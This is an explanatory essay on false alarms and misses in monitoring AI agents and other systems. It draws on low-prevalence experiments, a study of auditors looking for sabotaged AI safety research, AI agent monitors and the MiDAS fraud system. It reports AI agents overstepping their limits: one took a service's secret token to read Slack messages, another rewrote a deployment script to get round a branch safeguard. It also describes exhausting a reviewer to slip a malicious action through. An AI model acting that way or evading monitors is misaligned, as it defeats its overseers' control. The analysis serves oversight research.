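People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, describes it mostly as a change of threshold. People demand more evidence before they report a rare target, so they miss more and usually raise fewer false alarms. They also give up searching sooner when they find nothing. Some misses are hasty responses, which people can correct if they are allowed to change their last answer.

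Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. The effect is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt by Wolfe's group to reduce it with seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only change that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. But the bursts also caused more false alarms.

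People also adjust to how common each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A person reviewing agents could likewise notice common kinds of misbehaviour but miss rare ones.

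### Widening the category

Other experiments suggest that people flag more readily, not less, when targets become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these participants called some dots blue that they had called not blue at the start. Participants whose mix of dots stayed the same did not change their answers.

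The effect persisted when the experimenters warned participants that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked participants to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent. It also appeared with faces. When threatening faces became scarce, people began to see neutral ones as threatening.

In the experiment closest to oversight, Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short written research proposals. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

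It is less clear whether the extra rejections were false alarms. Levari and colleagues point out that a question such as whether a proposal is acceptable has no objectively correct answer, so they could not calculate error rates. The later rejections are mistakes only if the earlier, more lenient standard was right. The students were at least inconsistent, because their decision on an ambiguous proposal depended on what they had read before it.

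This kind of drift can hide an improvement in an agent's behaviour. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are ambiguous and reviewers at first flag a fifth of them, or 1% of all actions. A better version of the agent then cuts clear misbehaviour from 1% of actions to 0.1%. If the reviewers respond by flagging two fifths of the ambiguous actions, those flags rise to 2% of all actions. The total number of flags rises slightly, although the agent now misbehaves a tenth as often.

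### When to expect misses and when to expect false alarms

Levari and Wolfe later worked together on a study that tried to explain why they had found opposite effects. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 51 people who judged whether dots were blue while the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. Each person did this twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. People became more reluctant to call a dot blue when they got feedback and readier to do so when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed, so the difference came from their thresholds for calling a dot blue.

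Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback makes people more cautious about answering yes because it shows them that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. Without feedback, people can notice only that they keep answering no, and may start answering yes more often to compensate.

In the experiment by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, novices and medical professionals who received feedback grew more reluctant to call a cell a blast when blasts became less common, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, both groups showed little or no such change. Neither group showed the strong widening of categories that Levari and colleagues had found.

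Their review of earlier work suggests that people who know targets are rare can become more reluctant to report them, even without feedback. It also suggests that widening occurs most reliably when the standard is unclear, as with shades of colour. Experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person gave mixed results. Overall, the evidence for extra misses is stronger than the evidence for widening and comes from more kinds of task.

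A reviewer who checks agents for plainly destructive commands, and knows they are rare, is in much the same position as a luggage screener and will probably miss some. A reviewer who must decide whether an agent went beyond what the user wanted has a vaguer standard and may never learn whether a verdict was right. Those conditions favour a widening of what the reviewer counts as a violation, and so more false alarms. This is an extrapolation from experiments that used dots, cells and research proposals, not records of AI agents.

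Training with feedback might prevent the widening, but the caution it creates can persist after the training ends. In the blood-cell experiment, some novices received feedback during a run in which blasts were rare. When blasts again made up half the cells and the feedback stopped, these novices kept judging as strictly as before.

### Auditors who expected sabotage half the time

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) measured how often people suspect honest work. One researcher carried out ten AI safety projects in good faith and also produced twelve sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience then carried out 104 audits of these projects. For each audit, they had 90 minutes, the full record of the work and help from AI models, and they could run their own experiments. The organisers told them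 each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

At the end, each auditor stated a credence, their estimate of the probability that the project was sabotaged. If a credence of 50% or more counts as a flag, the auditors flagged 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of the 49 audits of benign ones. The table also gives their results at two other thresholds. The last two columns apply Bayes's rule to these rates.

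| Credence needed for a flag | Sabotaged audits flagged | Benign audits flagged | Precision if half are sabotaged | Precision if 1% are sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 51% | 31% | 62% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% | 61% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 53% | 1.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 54% to 30% would flag another 42% of the benign audits but only another 31% of the sabotaged ones, because credences in that range were more common for honest work. The auditors' overall AUROC was 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), so they may have done no better than chance.

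If 1% of 1,000 projects were sabotaged, auditors with the error rates in the middle row would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 344. The initial audits alone would take 1,500 hours.

The precision of 1.6% assumes that auditors would flag the same projects if they knew that sabotage was rare, an assumption that Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. By Bayes's rule, an auditor whose credence in sabotage starts and ends at 50% has found no net evidence of it. An auditor who starts at 1% and sees the same evidence should stay at 1% and not flag the project. To reach 50% from 1%, the auditor would need evidence strong enough to justify a credence of 99% in the experiment.

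Auditors who knew the true base rate would probably flag far fewer projects, but most of their flags could still be wrong. Their accuracy would depend on whether their most confident suspicions were much more reliable than the rest. The experiment had 49 benign audits, which is too few to measure very low false-alarm rates.

Honest research attracts suspicion because it also contains bugs, dead ends and doubtful choices. The auditors had the same difficulty as the monitors that had to tell cheating from honest failure, but innocent mistakes can occur in many more places in a research project. The organisers told the auditors to ignore small errors that did not change the main conclusion, but deciding which errors matter takes judgement.

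A project's benign label means only that the researcher didn't intend sabotage, so the work can still contain bugs. An auditor who flags an honest project because of a real bug has raised a false alarm about sabotage but may still have found something useful. All ten honest projects came from the same person, so the 35% false-alarm rate may partly reflect how that researcher works.

### Approving commands one at a time

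Unlike Shenoy's auditors, who set out to find wrongdoing, people who supervise a coding agent mostly want to get their own work done. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the 1,053 paid testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the experiment measured. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

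Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster. Even so, the decline goes against the widening effect, in which people become readier to object as dangerous commands remain scarce. It better fits the conditions for misses, because the command was plainly dangerous, such commands were rare, and approving each prompt was the quickest way to carry on.

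The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the automated monitor in this comparison. Without those rates, the share of dangerous commands caught is hard to interpret, because a tester who refused every prompt would have caught them all. The decline from 17% to 5% is also ambiguous. The testers may have stopped reading the prompts, which would make their refusals less informative, or they may have needed stronger signs of danger before refusing, which would also make them less likely to refuse harmless commands.

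In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If nearly all prompts are harmless, users refuse at most about 3% of the harmless ones. Suppose the testers also refused 3% of harmless commands and one command in 1,000 was dangerous. At their detection rate of 13.6%, fewer than one refusal in 200 would concern a dangerous command. Some of the other refusals would not be false alarms, though, because users may also refuse safe commands they don't want.

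Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission prompts out of habit. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when the decision is about the direction of their work. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoid the prompts altogether by starting in a mode that skips permission checks.

### A simulation of reviewer fatigue

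If reviewers get worse as they review more, each false alarm uses up attention that a later, correct flag may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. A monitor gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. After *n* reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

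where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to that number of reviews. After that, the chance falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, where it stays.

Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the monitor should flag so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to flag | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the monitor flags everything |
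|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, flagging everything is less safe than flagging about two thirds of the actions. By the formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions has only a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action among the last 60. Above a certain number of flags, the reviewer approves more dangerous actions out of fatigue than the extra flags bring to review.

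An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a monitor that flags 88% of harmless actions sends 44 out of 50 to a reviewer who has capacity for 25, and the reviewer then approves the malicious action about 40% of the time. If the monitor flags 26% instead, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions to exceed the reviewer's capacity.

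Turan stresses that these results come from a model and that its fatigue curve is assumed, not fitted to people. The simulated reviewer starts perfect and never rests, but about five in six of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. A reviewer whose chance of catching the command starts at 17% and falls to 5% has far less attention to lose, so the best share to flag could be quite different.

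The test cases also include an unusually high share of dangerous actions. A single author labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, a base rate of 66%. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so nearly all the reviewer's fatigue would come from false alarms, and a monitor that flagged two thirds of all actions would be flagging far too many. Turan also measured how much three reviewers disagreed about which actions were risky, but the reviewers were language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict characters, so their kappa of 0.52 is weak evidence of how much people would agree.

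## Records from systems in use

An organisation that runs a monitor can count the flags and have people check which were correct. It rarely checks the cases the monitor didn't flag, so it doesn't know how much misbehaviour occurred or how much the monitor missed. Published records therefore usually give either a false-alarm rate or a precision, and converting one into the other requires a base rate that nobody has measured.

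### False alarms that cost a retry

In March 2026 Anthropic published false-alarm rates for auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a two-stage monitor approves actions in place of the user. On 10,000 actions by agents its own employees were using, the rate fell from 8.5% after the first stage to 0.4%, or about 40 wrongly blocked actions, after both.

The second stage takes little extra computation, because its prompt differs from the first stage's only in the last instruction and the system can reuse its processing of the rest. But it also clears some actions that it should block, which raises the miss rate on the 52 overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the higher figure runs from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

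Anthropic has not published a base rate for overeager actions. The table shows the share of blocks that would be correct at three assumed base rates.

| Assumed base rate | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |

The unknown base rate matters far more here than the small number of overeager actions. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision changes only from 19% to 15% between the two ends of the miss rate's interval.

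The top row is probably too optimistic for Anthropic's own traffic. If 1% of the 10,000 actions had been overeager, the monitor should have blocked about 83 of them, but it blocked only about 40 actions in all. This argument fails if Anthropic removed the overeager actions before counting, and its announcement does not describe how the company determined that the actions were benign.

The monitor needs the user's messages to recognise harmless actions. Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's commands. It missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The standard rules also exempt routine work, such as installing software the project already lists. By default the monitor trusts only the code repository in use, so it may treat an upload to a company's own storage as a leak until somebody lists that storage as trusted.

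A wrong block usually does little harm because the agent can look for a safer route, though it has instructions not to work around the decision. According to Anthropic, a false alarm leads to a single retry. Suppose a retry wastes one minute and a correct block saves ten hours of repairs on average. Blocking then saves time overall if more than about 0.2% of blocks are correct, so the 2% in the bottom row would be enough. At Anthropic, the monitor once stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and deleting training jobs that occupied hundreds of processors.

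Some false alarms are more disruptive than a retry. If the user did want the old branches on the server deleted, the agent has no safer way to do it and has to ask. When Claude Code runs without a user present, repeated blocks end the process. Anthropic has since added a class of actions, including sending secrets outside the company, that the monitor should never approve, even at the user's request. After a false alarm in this class, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

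Anthropic published further tests of the monitor in August 2026, but no new false-alarm rate. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had attacked the monitor with artificial misbehaviour. In response, Anthropic reduced the monitor's miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving the monitor more information about the user's repository. The added information might also have lowered or raised the false-alarm rate.

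The August announcement also compares harm in real sessions, which Anthropic drew entirely from those a separate safety system had already flagged. A language model judged that 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of sessions in which users approved commands themselves. Neither percentage can serve as the missing base rate, because that would have to come from ordinary sessions.

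Auto mode now has a much wider range of users than the employees in the original test. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Other companies have different tools and storage, and their staff may phrase requests less precisely than Anthropic's employees, so the 0.4% rate may not apply to them.

### Alarms at a severity that has not occurred

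OpenAI uses a model to monitor its employees' coding agents. In March 2026 it reported that this monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, had checked tens of millions of agent runs, including the agents' reasoning. The monitor raised moderate-severity alerts for about 1,000 runs and no alerts at the highest severity. People review the more serious cases.

These counts limit how high the false-alarm rate could have been. If the monitor read at least 20 million runs, it raised a moderate alert on at most one in 20,000, so it can't have falsely flagged more than about 0.005% of benign runs at that level. The precision could still be anywhere from very low to very high. Employees deliberately testing the monitor triggered many of the alerts, and correct flags on staged cases are weak evidence of how accurate its flags are on ordinary work.

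OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a monitor that grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI writes that level 4 has only ever gone off by mistake or in artificial tests. Every level 4 flag on real work has therefore been false, which can happen when the base rate is close to zero.

If no agent has pursued such a plan, every flag at that level is false, so even a good monitor that rarely raises one will have a precision of zero. OpenAI gives no count of these flags, so their rate is unknown. An agent that hid its plan from the monitor would also be missing from the record.

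OpenAI used the same monitor to compare two models on 54,218 past tasks. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had each model write a new one using simulated tools, and had the monitor grade it. The monitor gave level 3 to 73 of the turns by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 of those by the newer GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53%. OpenAI does not report how many of these flags reviewers upheld. If 20 flags on each model were false, the real fall would be from 53 to 14, or 74%. The number of false flags may also differ between the models, because the monitor reads their reasoning and one model may word it in a way that looks more suspicious.

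Judging some of the level 3 examples requires deciding what the user's request covered. One user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Another user asked for emergency changes to go live from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to permit an exception. What Astra did is clear in both cases, but the second user might well have considered the exception part of the request.

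OpenAI has extended this kind of monitoring to customers who use Astra. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially severe problem. In some products the user can read an explanation and resume the work, but a conversation stopped through OpenAI's API cannot continue. A false alarm may therefore be a brief interruption for some customers but end the conversation for others. OpenAI cannot always give a detailed explanation, because it has promised some customers not to retain their data. Those customers have less information for judging whether a flag was correct.

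The option to resume came from an earlier monitor for a long-running model used inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the monitor's first version as deliberately conservative and reports that it was later tuned to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but does not report how common they were. Counting resumed sessions would give only a rough estimate of false alarms, because a user who wants the work finished may also resume after a correct flag.

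### Correct alerts about permitted work

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system for watching AI agents on employees' computers for attacks, leaks and breaches of company policy. The system has reached more than 7,200 machines and processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. It collects the user's prompts and the agent's reasoning and tool use. The paper gives the share of alerts that were correct but not the number of alerts.

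A language model screens the sessions and passes any that look doubtful to a second model for investigation. The second model can read a tool's source code, look up known attack methods and check the company's policies. Sessions that still look suspicious go to human analysts, who sort the alerts into three groups.

| Analysts' label | Share of alerts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 34% | An employee exposed a password or access key |
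| True positive, non-malicious | 17% | Uber's security staff tested its defences |
| False positive | 49% | An agent analysed a large body of code |

In the middle group, the monitor correctly recognised behaviour that looks like an attack, but the people behind it had permission, because Uber employs security teams to try to break into its own systems. The monitor's precision is 34% if its job is to find wrongdoing, which makes these alerts false alarms, and 51% if its job is to recognise methods of attack, which makes them correct.

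Rereading the session would not resolve such a case, because the session doesn't show the person's role. Li and colleagues conclude that the system needs to factor in who the user is. Simply exempting security staff would be risky, though, because an intruder who took over one of their accounts would go unnoticed.

Li and colleagues also argue that many alerts in the last group are cautious referrals of complicated sessions, not false positives of the kind found in a clean test. This distinction may help someone improve the system, but the analyst still has to read the session before dismissing the alert.

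The false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from these percentages. If one session in 100 raised an alert, 49 of the day's 100 alerts would be false, and the false-alarm rate would be about 0.5%. If one in 1,000 did, the rate would be about 0.05%. The detection rate cannot be calculated either, because the analysts labeled only sessions that raised an alert.

On the team's own benchmark, the system raised no false alarms on 260 benign tasks and caught 28 of 42 malicious ones. That result is compatible with the record from Uber. A system that wrongly flagged 1.1% of benign sessions would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 260, and at 10,000 sessions a day it would raise about 110 false alarms. Rival systems flagged between 30 and 40 of the same benign tasks, a rate that would produce more than 1,000 false alarms a day at Uber's volume.

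The benchmark also shows that this precision came with a lower detection rate. When Li and colleagues removed the first screening and sent every task to the second model, detection rose from 67% to 80%, but two benign tasks set off alarms. At that rate, two in 260, a day of 10,000 sessions would produce 77 false alarms. Although the screening model had instructions to pass on anything doubtful, it dismissed some attacks that the second model would have caught.

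Exposed credentials were the most common kind of correct alert, and the analysts soon had too many to review. The password or key had often left the company before the alert appeared. Uber therefore added a filter that scans each prompt, and can block it, before it goes to the agent. The filter looks for text in the format of known credentials and for strings random enough to be a key, and it does this without a language model.

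Although the filter scanned hundreds of thousands of sessions, 206 of the 212 distinct strings it identified as credentials were real, a precision of 97.2%. A key has a recognisable form, and an analyst can confirm that it is real without knowing why the user sent it. The precision might be lower if every block were counted, because a harmless string that triggered the filter every day would appear only once among the 212. Li and colleagues do not say how many credentials the filter missed.

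### Rare distress and divided clinicians

The same arithmetic applies to systems that look for users in distress instead of misbehaving agents. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a million users, that is 700 and 1,500 people, respectively.

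If a detector found 90% of the people in each group and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, about 6% of its flags for psychosis or mania would be correct, and about 12% of its flags for suicidal planning. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than one user in 1,600 for psychosis or mania and one in 740 for suicidal planning. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of cases.

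OpenAI does not publish the detection or false-alarm rates of its detectors, so readers cannot tell how accurate its estimates are. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 for psychosis or mania would produce more false flags than there are affected users, by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported figures significantly.

Low precision matters less when the response to a flag is mild. OpenAI mentions moving sensitive conversations to safer models and making crisis hotlines easier to reach. A user who is moved to a different model by mistake loses little, but the same error rate would be hard to defend if every flag led to a call to the police.

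Experts disagree at a later step, when they judge the replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies in serious mental-health situations agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That rate does not measure how well clinicians agree on which users are in distress.

If there were a single correct standard and two clinicians made independent errors equally often, 74% agreement would mean each was right about 85% of the time. But two clinicians who never made a careless mistake could also agree 74% of the time if they held different views of what a good reply is. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48 if each clinician called half the replies undesirable and 0.31 if each called a quarter undesirable.

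Disagreement between clinicians limits what an automated grader can achieve. A grader that copied one clinician perfectly would still differ from another on roughly a quarter of the replies, and each difference would count as a false alarm or a miss if the second clinician's verdicts were the answer key. These replies came from difficult conversations, so clinicians might agree more often about replies from ordinary ones.

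Comparisons between two models depend less on which clinician reviews the replies, since a strict reviewer is strict with both. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, depending on the kind of conversation. That supports OpenAI's claim that the replies improved, but it doesn't show what share of them was acceptable.

### Mismatched records as evidence of fraud

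From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed benefits. The system compared claims with other records, including the wages that employers reported, and penalized people based on its own flags.

Employers reported wages by the quarter and claimants reported them by the week, so MiDAS compared the two by spreading the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer correctly reports $6,500, which MiDAS spreads over 13 weeks as $500 a week. The claimant correctly reports earning nothing in the last eight weeks, so the program treats two accurate records as contradictory.

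Here a comparison raised an alarm over a harmless difference, and the next step did little to correct it. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of a federal appeals court ruling, describes the online questionnaire that MiDAS sent to people it had flagged. The questions were multiple choice and did not explain the grounds for suspicion. Anyone who did not respond, or who chose any affirmative answer, automatically received a finding of fraud with no human review. An honest person who never saw the questionnaire was treated like someone who had cheated. The penalty was four times the sum in question, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

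Published error rates for MiDAS cover different sets of cases. The state auditor reported in February 2016 that only 8% of fraud findings had been upheld on appeal, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who knew they were innocent had more reason to appeal, so the appeal results probably overstate the error rate for all findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that when the state first reviewed some of the cases, it found that 93% of the findings were wrong.

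The fullest count comes from the state's final review, which covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| How the state made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed | Findings upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

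Overall, the state reversed about 70% of the findings. It reversed findings much less often when an investigator had been involved, but this does not prove that the investigators made the difference, because the program may have referred a different kind of case to them. The state was also judging its own earlier decisions. For comparison, administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in all the cases they heard in the year to September 2016.

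The state says that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Many of these flags would count as correct if misbehaviour meant any overpayment. But MiDAS was looking for fraud, which requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is weak evidence of intent.

An earlier progress report gives more detail on the cases that involved staff. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the first 6,872 reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages. The US Department of Labor had disallowed this practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer could supply wages for each week, which employers often did not do. The reversals therefore show that the agency lacked proof of fraud, but some of the claimants may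 still have been dishonest.

Better information would have prevented other errors. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the relevant information was already on file but had arrived after the original decision. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that state records also point to a fault in importing data, so MiDAS often issued accusations based on incomplete information.

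None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, because calculating one requires the number of honest claims that MiDAS checked. As with the face-recognition system in Cardiff, most flags could be wrong even if the program flagged only a small share of honest people. But the rarity of fraud cannot fully explain the wrong flags in Michigan, because averaging made correct records look suspicious and would have done so however common fraud was.

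The appeals system had little capacity to catch the errors in time. According to the state audit, the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, although it had begun to grow before MiDAS started (FOX 17, 2016). That August, the agency stopped making fraud findings automatically and left the decision to trained staff. Two years later, it was still refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed.

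## How false-alarm rates are estimated

Estimating a false-alarm rate requires finding out which cases were benign. The most direct method starts with cases already known to be benign. Other methods use a sample that people check or error rates from an earlier test, and a few are designed to work without correct answers. Methods that need fewer correct answers require more assumptions.

### Testing on known-benign cases

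If a monitor flags *x* of *n* benign cases, the estimated false-alarm rate is *x*/*n*. Another sample would give a slightly different figure, so testers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The textbook interval, *x*/*n* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when flags are rare. With no flags at all, it runs from zero to zero. The Wilson interval doesn't have this fault. With *f̂* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

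(*f̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*f̂*(1 − *f̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage experiment flagged 17 of 49 benign audits, a false-alarm rate of 35% with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 49%. Anthropic's monitor wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 actions, a rate of about 0.4% with an interval of 0.3% to 0.5%.

If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent benign cases raise no flag is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the auditors had flagged none of the 49 benign audits, their true rate could still have been near 6%. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 benign cases without a flag. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, or about 4,700 if one case is flagged.

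Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The study was commissioned and used synthetic messages. In three of the six categories, the service flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless English messages, so every flag it raised was correct. But the upper limit of the confidence interval for the false-alarm rate was 3.2%. Tuzhykov calculates from that limit and the lower limit for the detection rate that as few as 20% of flags might be correct if 1% of messages were harmful.

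A larger sample narrows the interval, but the estimate still applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. Across all languages, the service flagged 5.8% of the harmless messages made by minimally editing a harmful one, and none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and everyday messages. Tuzhykov therefore advises platforms to measure false alarms on their own traffic.

These formulas also assume that the cases are independent, and actions from one session often aren't. The usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of actions per session and *ρ* is the correlation between flags in the same session. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 benign actions from 60 sessions of 50, and the correlation is 0.1. The sample is equivalent to only about 510 independent actions, so if none are flagged, the test shows only that the rate is below 0.6%.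 Taking one action from each of 3,000 sessions avoids the problem.

### Adjudicating flags and sampling the rest

In live traffic, nobody knows beforehand which cases are benign. Most organisations therefore have people check whether each flag is correct, which measures the monitor's precision but not its false-alarm rate.

If misbehaviour is rare, an organisation can approximate the false-alarm rate from the share of cases the monitor flags and the share of those flags that are false. For example, if the monitor flags 1.2% of cases and 83% of those flags are false, it flags about 1% of benign cases, because nearly all cases are benign. But the organisation can't tell from the flags how much misbehaviour the monitor missed, or whether misbehaviour is in fact rare.

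Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate tests. A man usually gets a prostate biopsy only if his blood level of prostate-specific antigen is above some threshold, so little is known about cancer in men below it, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. Verification bias is the distortion caused when a test's result affects who gets the definitive check. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only positive results makes the detection rate look too high and specificity look too low. The checked sample then contains no misses and no benign cases that the test let through, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both come out at 100%.

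The remedy is to check some unflagged cases too. A simple random sample wastes most of the reviewers' time when misbehaviour is rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Reviewers can instead check a large share of the flagged cases and a small share of the rest, then weight each checked case by the number of cases it represents.

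Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* for language models that scan records of AI agents taking tests. The scanners looked for flaws in the tests themselves, such as broken tools or an unclear answer format. For each test, the team aimed to have people check 25 flagged records and 25 unflagged ones. The table shows the GPT-5.4 scanner's results on two kinds of flaw, before and after weighting.

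| Flaw | Detection, raw | Detection, weighted (95% interval) | False-alarm rate, raw | False-alarm rate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear answer format | 14/20 = 70% | 25% (13% to 51%) | 24/143 = 17% | 3% |
| Broken tools | 9/10 = 90% | 74% (42% to 100%) | 46/157 = 29% | 11% |

For answer format, the published rates imply that the scanner flagged about 40 of 895 records. People checked 38 of those but only 125 of the roughly 855 others, so each unflagged record they checked represents about seven. The six misses they found therefore represent about 41, against about 15 correct flags, which gives a detection rate of roughly 26%. The published figure of 25% uses separate weights for each test. Each benign record that the scanner passed also counts about seven times, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 17% to 3%. Precision stays at 37% because it depends only on flagged records.

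A few misses can thus determine the whole detection rate. The rate for broken tools depends on a single miss, and the simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* suggest that standard corrections are unreliable with so few misses. The published intervals can also mislead. In Mohl and colleagues' development data, one scanner caught all ten flaws that people had confirmed, and its interval runs from 100% to 100% because the method resamples the observed data, which contained no misses. Even for a simple random sample of ten, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%.

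Weighting works only if reviewers check a random sample of the cases in each group. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a widely used medical correction by Begg and Greenes, which applies the share of sick patients among those checked to the unchecked patients with the same test result. The correction depends on what Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, call the missing-at-random assumption. Here this means that checked and unchecked patients with the same test result and other recorded information are equally likely to be sick. If reviewers choose unflagged sessions that look odd, they will find more misses than they would in a random sample, and the weights will multiply the excess.

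Reviewers should also decide without seeing whether the monitor raised a flag. The reviewers who checked the scanners' final results could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their grades towards agreeing with it.

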